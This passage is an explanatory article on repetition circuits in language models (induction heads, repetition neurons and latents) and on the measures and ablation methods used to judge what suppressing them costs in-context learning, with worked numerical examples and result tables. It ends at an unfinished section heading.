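# What suppressing repetition circuits costs in-context learning

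## What are repetition circuits, and what useful work do they do?

Repetition circuits are the parts of a language model that make it more likely to repeat text from earlier in its context. They help the model reuse names, continue patterns and follow worked examples. They are also involved in a common failure in which the model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit.

Repeating something from the context can be correct or a mistake. If a programmer has written `total_cost = price * quantity` and the next line begins `print(total_`, the right continuation is `cost`, which repeats the earlier name. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a mistaken repeat by E2B, a small model in Google's Gemma 4 family. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the model got the first 47 entries mostly right, then gave Volans for every entry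 from 48 to 88. At default settings, it looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt.

A loop is unwanted output in which a model keeps repeating the same token, phrase or list entry, whereas useful copying is repetition that the task calls for. Many systems offer a crude remedy for loops called a repetition penalty. This setting makes every token less probable once it has appeared, so it suppresses useful copying too. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised it to 1.30 on E4B, a larger Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with steadily worse syntax. The program needed the Rust command `writeln!` many times. The penalty made that name less probable, and the model began to write `writable!`, which does not exist. The penalty also garbled stock refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". Researchers who intervene inside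 the model hope to be more selective.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a series of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, where it becomes part of the context for the next prediction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability.

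Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, to which every layer adds its results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate but which does no processing itself. Layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and feed-forward networks, which work on each position separately. The units of the feed-forward networks are the neurons relevant here. The model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

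Heads and layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a researcher can leave one output out and see what changes, which is called ablation. Ablation does not perfectly isolate the effect of that output, because later layers then receive a different input than they normally would.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that completes the pattern "A B ... A" with B. It is the best understood of the model components that repeat text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it as a case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

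*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) illustrates how induction heads work with a text that contains "vintage cars" and, later, "vintage" again. In a layer before the induction head, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. At "cars", it adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "vintage".

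The induction head's first step is prefix matching. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position, and the attention weights sum to one. At the second "vintage", the query encodes "vintage". The matching key is at "cars", because the previous-token head has marked that position with the token before it. The induction head therefore attends to "cars" instead of the first "vintage". Elhage and colleagues identify this one-token shift of the keys as what makes the mechanism work.

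The second step is copying. The head carries the content of the position it attends to, "cars", to the current position and raises the logit of "cars" there.

The mechanism needs at least two layers. A single head compares what two positions contain, and the position of "cars" contains nothing about "vintage" unless an earlier layer has added it. When the current token has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. The layout of GPT-2 small, a small language model, fits this account. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) located two previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 of the model and two induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

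Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads do much more than repeat phrases word for word. In-context learning is the use of information earlier in the prompt to predict or answer better, with no change to the model's weights. An induction head that sees "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" promotes "sat", which is already a simple case. Induction heads can also match loosely, so that a token similar to A promotes something similar to B. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones.

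*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a study of how models handle sentences that name an option twice, lists repeating items in a list among the jobs of induction heads, along with naming the right person at the end of a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". Induction heads may also support few-shot learning, which is in-context learning from a handful of worked examples. In one of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the prompt labels letter sequences such as "X H X H" with "Foo" and random sequences with "Bar", and the model must label a new one. Word-for-word copying helps little because the new sequence may not have appeared before, but a looser match to sequences with the same pattern could supply the label.

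The two steps work the same way whether or not a repeat is wanted, so an earlier match has the same effect after "total_" as after the fiftieth list number.

### The prefix-matching score

To ablate induction heads, a researcher first has to find them among the thousand or more heads in a large model. The usual test is to show the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the only clue to the next token is what followed the current one the first time. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head might attend to a plausible next word for many other reasons, such as grammar or a familiar phrase.

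Crosbie and Shutova drew 50 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest 4%, and repeated the sequence four times. For each token, they measured how much of a head's attention goes to the tokens that directly followed the same token in earlier repeats. The head's prefix-matching score is the average of these values over five such sequences.

A toy version shows four tokens twice: "lamp river seven glass lamp river seven glass". At the second "river", a head should attend to the first "seven", the token that followed the first "river". Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention there, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 on the corresponding places at the second "lamp", "seven" and "glass". Its score is the mean of the four, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score far lower.

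About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The scores have no natural boundary, so which heads count as induction heads depends on the cut-off researchers choose, such as the top 1% or 3%.

The prefix-matching score also covers only half of the definition, because it measures where a head attends but not how the head then affects the logits. Olsson and colleagues require both properties, and *Interpretability in the Wild* tested copying separately by checking whether a head's output pointed towards the token that came next. Crosbie and Shutova argue that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify induction heads in practice, though they acknowledge that it is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

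### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward neurons offer a second place to look. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for neurons that become active once a loop has begun. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and marked the onset of each loop, which they set at the point where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. For every neuron they then took its mean activation over the 30 tokens after the onset, and subtracted its mean over the 30 tokens before:

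Δ = (mean activation after onset) − (mean activation before onset)

The neurons with the largest differences are the repetition neurons.

This invented example uses two texts and windows of three tokens instead of 30. Before the onset, a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first text and 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the second, for a mean of 0.2 across both texts. After the onset, it has activations of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 in the first text and 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in the second, for a mean of 1.3. The difference is 1.1. A second neuron averages 2.0 before the onset and 2.1 after it. It is more active than the first neuron in both windows, but it ranks far lower because its difference is only 0.1.

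Hiraoka and Inui found that only a small number of neurons had very large differences. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the loop continued. They suspect that such neurons lead the model to treat copying the earlier text as its task, much as it would infer a task from examples in a prompt. Setting these neurons to zero reduces the number of loops, but most remain.

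The definition has two gaps that matter for judging what a model loses when these neurons are removed. It compares looping text with the ordinary text before it, not with useful copying, so a neuron that responds to any repeated passage, including a quotation, would rank as high as one specific to loops. It also covers only verbatim repetition, since a text counted only if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals. The constellation list would probably fail that test because its numbers change from line to line.

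### Repetition latents

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it an awkward unit to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x is the activation vector at some position, the autoencoder approximates it as

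x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the f values are zero at any given position. The directions are also called latents or features.

Steering turns up a latent by adding its direction d to the activations x, giving x + λd, where λ sets the strength. A repetition latent is one that makes the output more repetitive when it is turned up. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned up candidate latents, scored the resulting text for repetition, and kept the latents whose score reached a set threshold.

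So researchers label a neuron by its activity during loops, and a latent by its ability to cause repetition. Causing repetition is stronger evidence, but a latent that can start a loop when amplified doesn't necessarily cause the loops that arise on their own, and suppressing it may not stop them. The test also doesn't distinguish loops from copying, because a latent that strengthened all reuse of the context would easily pass. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which used repetition latents to provoke loops in Qwen models, found that they were also highly active in two examples of benign repetition.

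Strictly, a circuit is a set of components together with an account of how they connect to produce a behaviour. Induction heads have such an account, but repetition neurons and repetition latents are so far closer to lists of candidate components, so the term "circuit" fits them only loosely.

### Why loops reinforce themselves

Each time a model repeats a sentence, another repeat becomes more probable, so one accidental repeat can lead to many. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by placing the same sentence in the context up to 100 times and recording the probability of each of its tokens. For example, once "I love oranges" is in the context, a second "I love" makes "oranges" more probable than the first did. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost steadily and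 then levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in LLaMA-7B's input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The same reinforcement appeared in models from 125 million to 65 billion parameters, even for strings of random tokens. Induction heads may be one reason, because each further copy adds another place where the same token is followed by the same next token.

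Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer also get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that their next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, and that the models grow more confident with each repetition. In an artificial graph-search task, one looping example in every thousand training examples was enough to produce this build-up. Such rare examples barely affected the start of an output, but once the model had looped, it became less and less likely to break out. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that in reasoning models the meaning begins to repeat before the wording does.

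A model's confidence at the start of a loop seems to vary. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) studied Pythia-1.4B, a smaller and older model, and found high confidence from the first cycle when a loop arose after ordinary text. When the researchers induced the same loop by showing the sequence twice in the prompt, confidence started low and rose quickly. They had selected prompts that lead straight into a loop, which may explain part of the contrast with the reasoning models.

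Yan and colleagues traced the reinforcement to models' training text. In a Wikipedia corpus of 5.7 billion tokens, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model that raises the probability of repeated words is therefore predicting ordinary writing correctly. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a long article has to repeat names and set phrases.

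The same tendency supports few-shot learning. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions with worked examples, but blanked out the questions and answer texts in those examples. The model still answered with A, B, C or D. It did this much less reliably when they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, so the repeated formatting was keeping the output in the right form. Repetition could also mislead the model. After examples that repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True", it judged a sentence about falling revenue to be positive.

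A part that strengthens repetition may therefore have several functions, and counting loops doesn't measure how removing it affects the others. If the same heads, neurons and latents produce both loops and useful copying, removing them could also make the model worse at useful copying.

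## How is the cost of suppressing them measured?

Researchers commonly use four measures of what a model loses when they remove a component: how much worked examples help it, how much its prediction error falls over a long text, how well it copies text exactly, and its perplexity. Each measure can miss a serious loss, and the result also depends on how researchers remove the component.

### Few-shot accuracy against zero-shot accuracy

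A zero-shot prompt contains the question without worked examples. The difference between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy measures how much the model gains from the examples. Crosbie and Shutova call this difference the ICL (in-context learning) benefit and calculate how much of it an ablation removes. Suppose a model scores 60% with no examples and 80% with ten, a benefit of 20 points. If an ablation changes the scores to 58% and 68%, the benefit has halved but zero-shot accuracy has fallen only 2 points, so the model has mainly lost the ability to use examples.

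The benefit can also shrink because zero-shot accuracy rises. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated a random 3% of the heads in InternLM2-20B, the benefit on a pronoun task fell more than when they ablated induction heads, partly because the random ablation had improved zero-shot accuracy. A study therefore needs to report zero-shot and few-shot accuracy as well as the difference between them.

Suppressing repetition circuits cannot reduce the benefit of examples much on tasks where examples add little. For instance, a model may already know from training that a scathing film review is negative. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran some tasks with the labels "Foo" and "Bar", whose meaning the model can learn only from the examples.

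Standard benchmarks can be similarly insensitive to differences in in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained billion-parameter models on ordinary text, with or without added snippets of copied random tokens. On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, one of the snippet-trained models averaged 24.3 and the model trained only on ordinary text averaged 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained without snippets was clearly better. A steady benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has not harmed in-context learning.

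Accuracy can also hide a loss because it averages over different kinds of input. In this invented example, a model labels 100 letter sequences that follow a pattern and 100 that don't. Recall is the share of each kind that the model labels correctly.

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on patterned sequences | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Recall on unpatterned sequences | 0.60 | 0.90 |
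| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Accuracy falls by only 15 points, but the model recognises a third as many patterns as before. It now answers "no pattern" for 160 of the 200 sequences, and this bias makes it correct more often on the unpatterned ones.

### Loss late in the context minus loss early in it

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss usually falls over the course of a text, because later predictions can draw on more context. Olsson and colleagues use this fall to measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks:

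score = (loss on the 500th token) − (loss on the 50th token)

The score is averaged over many texts, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. Models with induction heads score about −0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The score doesn't show which abilities have changed. It is also nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts better throughout. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the range the score measures.

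The measure gave an odd result when Olsson and colleagues ablated heads other than induction heads in small models. Most of these ablations seemed to improve in-context learning. This happens because a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from earlier text, so damaging ordinary prediction leaves more room for earlier text to help.

Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference, or score, of −0.4. An ablation raises the losses to 3.5 and 2.9. The model is worse at both positions, but its score "improves" to −0.6 because the earlier text makes up for part of the damage by the 500th token. Reporting both losses would show that the model got worse.

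### Exact copying

The most direct test of copying measures how well the model reproduces a string of random tokens. Usually, the prompt repeats the string, and the test records the probability the model assigns to each token in the later copies.

Prompting the model with several copies of one string is a weak test of how much suppression harms in-context learning, for two reasons. The prefix-matching score relies on the same kind of text, so removing the highest-scoring heads is almost bound to hurt performance on the test. The prompt also looks like a loop, and it isn't obvious that a good model should produce another copy. Asking the model to quote a serial number once and then answer a question about it would be closer to useful copying, because the model has to stop copying as well as start.

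Exact copying also doesn't test whether a model can match looser patterns. One of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks requires a model to treat "grape shark" and "fig panda" as the same pattern, a fruit followed by an animal. A model could lose this ability and still copy a random string perfectly.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity on ordinary human-written text is a useful check for general damage, but it can barely change even when the model loses much of its ability to copy. Suppose only 2% of tokens depend on copying, and an ablation raises the loss on each of them from 0.1 to 3.0. The model has almost stopped copying, but its perplexity rises only from 10 to about 10.6.

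Improvements in other predictions can hide even this small rise. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* as its induction heads formed during training. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Removing induction heads could reverse both changes, which would partly cancel out when averaged.

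Perplexity is a much poorer guide to text that the model has generated. Researchers usually have a second language model score the output, and that model also assigns high probability to loops. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a test that adds copies of a text's last four tokens to its end. The repetitive versions got better perplexity scores.

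Falling into a loop can greatly lower the perplexity of a model's output. If a model generates 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, their perplexity is 10. If it then loops for 80 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the perplexity of the whole output drops to about 1.65.

An intervention that stops loops can raise perplexity while improving the text, and one that causes loops can lower perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that when researchers altered models' internal activations, perplexity did not match ratings of the text's coherence, and highly repetitive answers could score well on perplexity. *RangeSWA* (2026), a study of long-text generation, interprets perplexity alongside word variety and the share of repeated four-word sequences. These two measures help detect loops, but they also count a correct quotation as repetition.

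### Ways of removing a component

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. The component may never output zero in normal use, so later layers can receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the resulting damage spoofing and distinguish it from the loss of the component's information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant output that does the least harm.

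Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model must choose the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements carries information about the particular sentence, so they attribute the extra damage to spoofing. Zero ablation can thus greatly overstate what a component contributes. Unnatural states can also make a wrong explanation look right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives synthetic examples in which such states activate hidden pathways that produce the expected behaviour.

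Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. Crosbie and Shutova used 500 samples of ordinary English, each 3,000 tokens long. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the average keeps whatever is constant across the reference texts and removes what varies. An average over looping texts could therefore preserve the signal that a researcher wants to remove.

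A narrower method leaves an induction head running but blocks its induction attention pattern. Crosbie and Shutova stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. They set those attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces the attention weights to zero and redistributes the attention among the remaining positions. This tests the induction mechanism rather than everything the head does. In InternLM2-20B, however, blocking the pattern usually did more harm than replacing the whole head's output with its average, perhaps because the head then passed on information from the wrong positions.

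Scaling multiplies a component's output by a number such as 0.5, so researchers can vary the strength of the suppression. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other methods also suppress components by different amounts, which researchers usually don't measure. They studied true and false statements on a scale where +1 is a component's normal activation for one statement and −1 is its activation for a matching statement with the opposite answer.

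A hypothetical repetition neuron might have an activation of 6 during loops and 4 in ordinary text. On the same scale, those values become +1 and −1, and an activation of zero becomes −5. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes it far below its level in ordinary text. Multiplying its activation by two thirds would lower it to 4 during a loop, but also to about 2.7 in ordinary text.

### Compensation by later layers

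Ablation can also understate a component's contribution, because later layers may make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates self-repair with a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because compensation supplies the other 0.3. In the paper's experiments on ordinary text, compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

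Part of it comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges everything that remains.

Another part of the compensation comes from components that oppose the head. Some later heads normally reduce the logit of a token that earlier heads have promoted, and they reduce it less when the promotion stops. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general is a weakening of opposition that was already present, not a backup switching on. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that the known opposing heads explain only part of the compensation. When they removed ten heads that retrieve a name from the context in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Weaker opposition from the known opposing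 heads supplied 0.32, and changes in all the other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51. Rescaling accounted for most of the rest.

Removing heads one at a time can understate their importance because other heads can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. They ranked near the bottom for importance when ablated individually, but near the top in a test that removed the three main heads first.

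Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Gupta and colleagues compared models after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. Pythia-410M compensated for the whole loss, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits. These experiments tested name prediction, not looping, but they suggest that a fix that appears to do little harm in a small model could do more in a large one. Compensation could also restore some of the looping that an intervention was meant to remove.

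### A minimum test of selectivity

An intervention is selective if it reduces loops without reducing useful copying or few-shot learning. A test of selectivity should at least measure the loop rate, few-shot accuracy and exact copying, and repeat all three measurements with a random control. The loop rate is the share of outputs that fall into a loop, and it should include near-repeats, such as list entries that differ only in their numbers.

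The random control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen components. This is needed because removing almost any part of a model can hurt its performance. Crosbie and Shutova drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, so that depth could not explain the difference between the two results. One random draw isn't enough. In Sabry and Belz's smallest model, removing random heads raised the average score on the simpler tasks by 17.0%.

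Even a clear difference from the random control doesn't show that a component serves only one purpose. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and feed-forward layers that mattered for each of six tasks. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a different method of finding the sets, the difference was 5.4 points.

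Researchers should also compare interventions at equal loop reduction. Suppose method A cuts the loop rate from 40% to 20% and copying accuracy from 95% to 90%, while method B cuts the loop rate to 5% and copying accuracy to 70%. Method A loses less copying accuracy, but it also removes fewer loops. If weakening B until its loop rate is 20% raises its copying accuracy to 94%, B preserves copying better than A. Researchers should compare few-shot accuracy at the same loop rate.

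If suppressing random components never lowers the loop rate to 20%, researchers can suppress the same number of components at the same strength as in the main experiment and report the resulting loop rate. If random components reduce loops just as much with the same loss of in-context learning, the chosen components have no demonstrated advantage.

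## What is lost when induction heads are removed?

Language models are much worse at copying and at learning patterns from their prompts when their induction heads are removed. In some tests on Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores eliminated most of what the model gained from worked examples. These experiments measured in-context learning and did not count loops, so they don't show whether removal reduces repetition. It may not, because removing heads sometimes makes output more repetitive.

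### One head at a time in small models

The claim that in-context learning depends on induction heads comes from Olsson and colleagues. They ran ablations in twelve small models with one to six layers. Half had only attention heads, and the rest also had feed-forward layers. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the in-context learning score.

The researchers first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again without the chosen head, forcing all the others to attend to the same places as before. This measures the information a head sends towards the output, but not its effect on where later heads attend. The method would therefore miss much of what a previous-token head does, since it mainly affects where induction heads attend.

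In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in the models with feed-forward layers, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that they account for most of it in those models only suggestive. Zeroing a head can disrupt the neurons that depend on its output, which makes the head seem more important than it is. Another head can also compensate for the loss, which hides the role of the one removed. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score, for unexplained reasons.

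Olsson and colleagues have no ablations for their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A full set requires more compute as models grow, because there are more heads to remove and each run takes more computation. For these models, they relied mainly on timing. Induction heads appeared early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and more than 75% of the final in-context learning score developed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them.

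The paper itself raises another possible explanation for the timing. A model may learn in this window to combine the work of several layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. In a large model, those other mechanisms could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so they couldn't time the changes precisely.

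Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each of eight public models with up to 410 million parameters and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. For comparison, he removed 24 random heads, one at a time.

In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing the top induction head did significantly more harm than removing a random head. The effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads in OPT-125M and 2.1 above it in Pythia-410M. In the three GPT-2 models, the effect was close to zero, and in one of them the score moved slightly in the other direction. Pythia-70M lost a lot of copying ability, but the effects of removing random heads varied widely there, so the loss did not stand out.

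Even the significant losses were small. Pythia-160M's copying score changed by 1.65 from −17.7, or about 9%. The change was about 4% in OPT-125M and under 1% in Pythia-410M. The top head in GPT-2 puts more than 90% of its attention on the correct position in repeated random text, so it is very unlikely to be a false positive. The losses are more likely small because other induction heads can do the same work.

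Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole feed-forward block in the same layer as each head, and writes that this did comparable or greater damage. Removing the block had a larger effect than removing the head in five of the eight models, but it did less harm in all three models where the head's effect was significant. In Pythia-160M, for example, removing the block changed the score by 0.65, while removing the head changed it by 1.65. The comparison is also uneven because a feed-forward block is far larger than one attention head.

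Pythia-160M predicts real words better than impossible strings of letters, and removing its top induction head left this difference intact, which suggests that the damage is fairly specific.

### Letter patterns and word pairs

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads in groups from two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B.

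In the first tasks, the model must recognise a pattern it has seen only in the prompt. Three of these tasks use letters, and the model must tell random sequences from ones that alternate ("X H X H"), repeat the final letter ("V D D D") or read the same in both directions ("X B V B X"). Others use pairs of words. In one, the model must tell fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs, and in another, vegetable-vehicle pairs from body part-instrument pairs.

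The model's answer is whichever label, "Foo" or "Bar", it gives the higher probability, so guessing scores about 50%. In the two-label word tasks, the examples never include "mango monkey" if the question is "mango shark", so the model can't find the answer just by looking up the same fruit. A harder version mixes the categories and uses four labels, so the model has to consider both words, and guessing scores about 25%.

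This table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent, with ten examples in the prompt for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated final letter | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
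| Mirrored letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |
| Fruit and animal, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Vegetable and vehicle, four labels | 81.3 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 68.6 |

Removing the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced the model's performance to chance on all three letter tasks. Removing random heads lowered scores by 7 to 12 points on the same tasks, so roughly 21 to 32 points of the loss are specific to the induction heads.

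Accuracy on the word pairs fell less when only 1% of heads were removed, provided the model had enough examples. With five examples, the removal cut accuracy on fruit and animal pairs from 83.1% to 72.1%, but with ten, the damaged model reached 96.2%. The extra examples did not help the damaged model with alternating letters. Its accuracy went from 61.9% to 59.7%, while the intact model's rose from 67.3% to 91.3%. This may be because the first word of a pair is enough to identify its label in the two-label version, whereas the letter tasks require the model to compare several positions.

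InternLM2-20B, shown below, lost less on most tasks.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Repeated final letter | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| Mirrored letters | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| Fruit and animal | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
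| Vegetable and vehicle | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| Fruit and animal, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |
| Vegetable and vehicle, four labels | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 54.8 | 74.6 |

Tripling the number of removed heads barely changed the model's results on the letter tasks, which stayed well above chance. On the four-label tasks, however, most of the damage appeared only with the larger removal. Removing the same percentage of heads can thus do little damage to one model or task and much more to another.

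Crosbie and Shutova repeated the experiments with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The results for induction heads were similar, though Llama-3-8B scored about ten points higher on the two-label word pairs when 3% of the heads were removed. The results for the random controls changed more. Zeroing 3% of random heads left accuracy on alternating letters at 91.2%, compared with 79.7% in the table. These random heads came from any layer except the last, rather than only from the layers containing the induction heads, so some of the harm in the main experiment may come from disturbing important layers.

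### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven ordinary classification tasks, and examples improved Llama-3-8B's accuracy on six of them. These six tasks are answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and judging whether a comment is hate speech (ETHOS), whether one statement follows from another (RTE), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence expresses an opinion (SUBJ), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WIC). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model gained from having ten examples instead of none.

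| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | −5.8 | 5.1 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| WIC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

SUBJ provides the clearest evidence. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered ten-shot accuracy from 74.7% to 60.7% but barely changed zero-shot accuracy, which went from 52.6% to 52.7%. This eliminated 64% of the gain from examples, while removing random heads eliminated 12%.

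The other results are less dramatic. Crosbie and Shutova report a 113% reduction in the benefit of examples on SST-2, but that benefit was originally only 2.2 points. On WIC, removing random heads did more than half as much harm as removing induction heads. The result for InternLM2-20B on RTE was clearer. Its gain from examples fell from 6.0 to 2.9 points with 3% of induction heads removed, but was 6.1 with random heads removed. On SUBJ, its gain fell from 20.3 to 9.0 points with induction heads removed, but only to 19.0 with random heads removed.

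The losses were much larger when Crosbie and Shutova replaced the natural labels with "Foo" and "Bar". On SST-2, removing 1% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's ten-shot accuracy by only 2.1 points when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative". With the meaningless labels, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it to 93.0%. Accuracy on SUBJ and ETHOS fell from about 70% to about 50%.

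The model seems to have lost much of its ability to learn from the examples what each label means. Its ability to judge the reviews probably didn't suffer, since the reviews are the same in both versions of SST-2. Researchers who test a fix for repetition loops only on tasks with familiar labels could easily miss this loss.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

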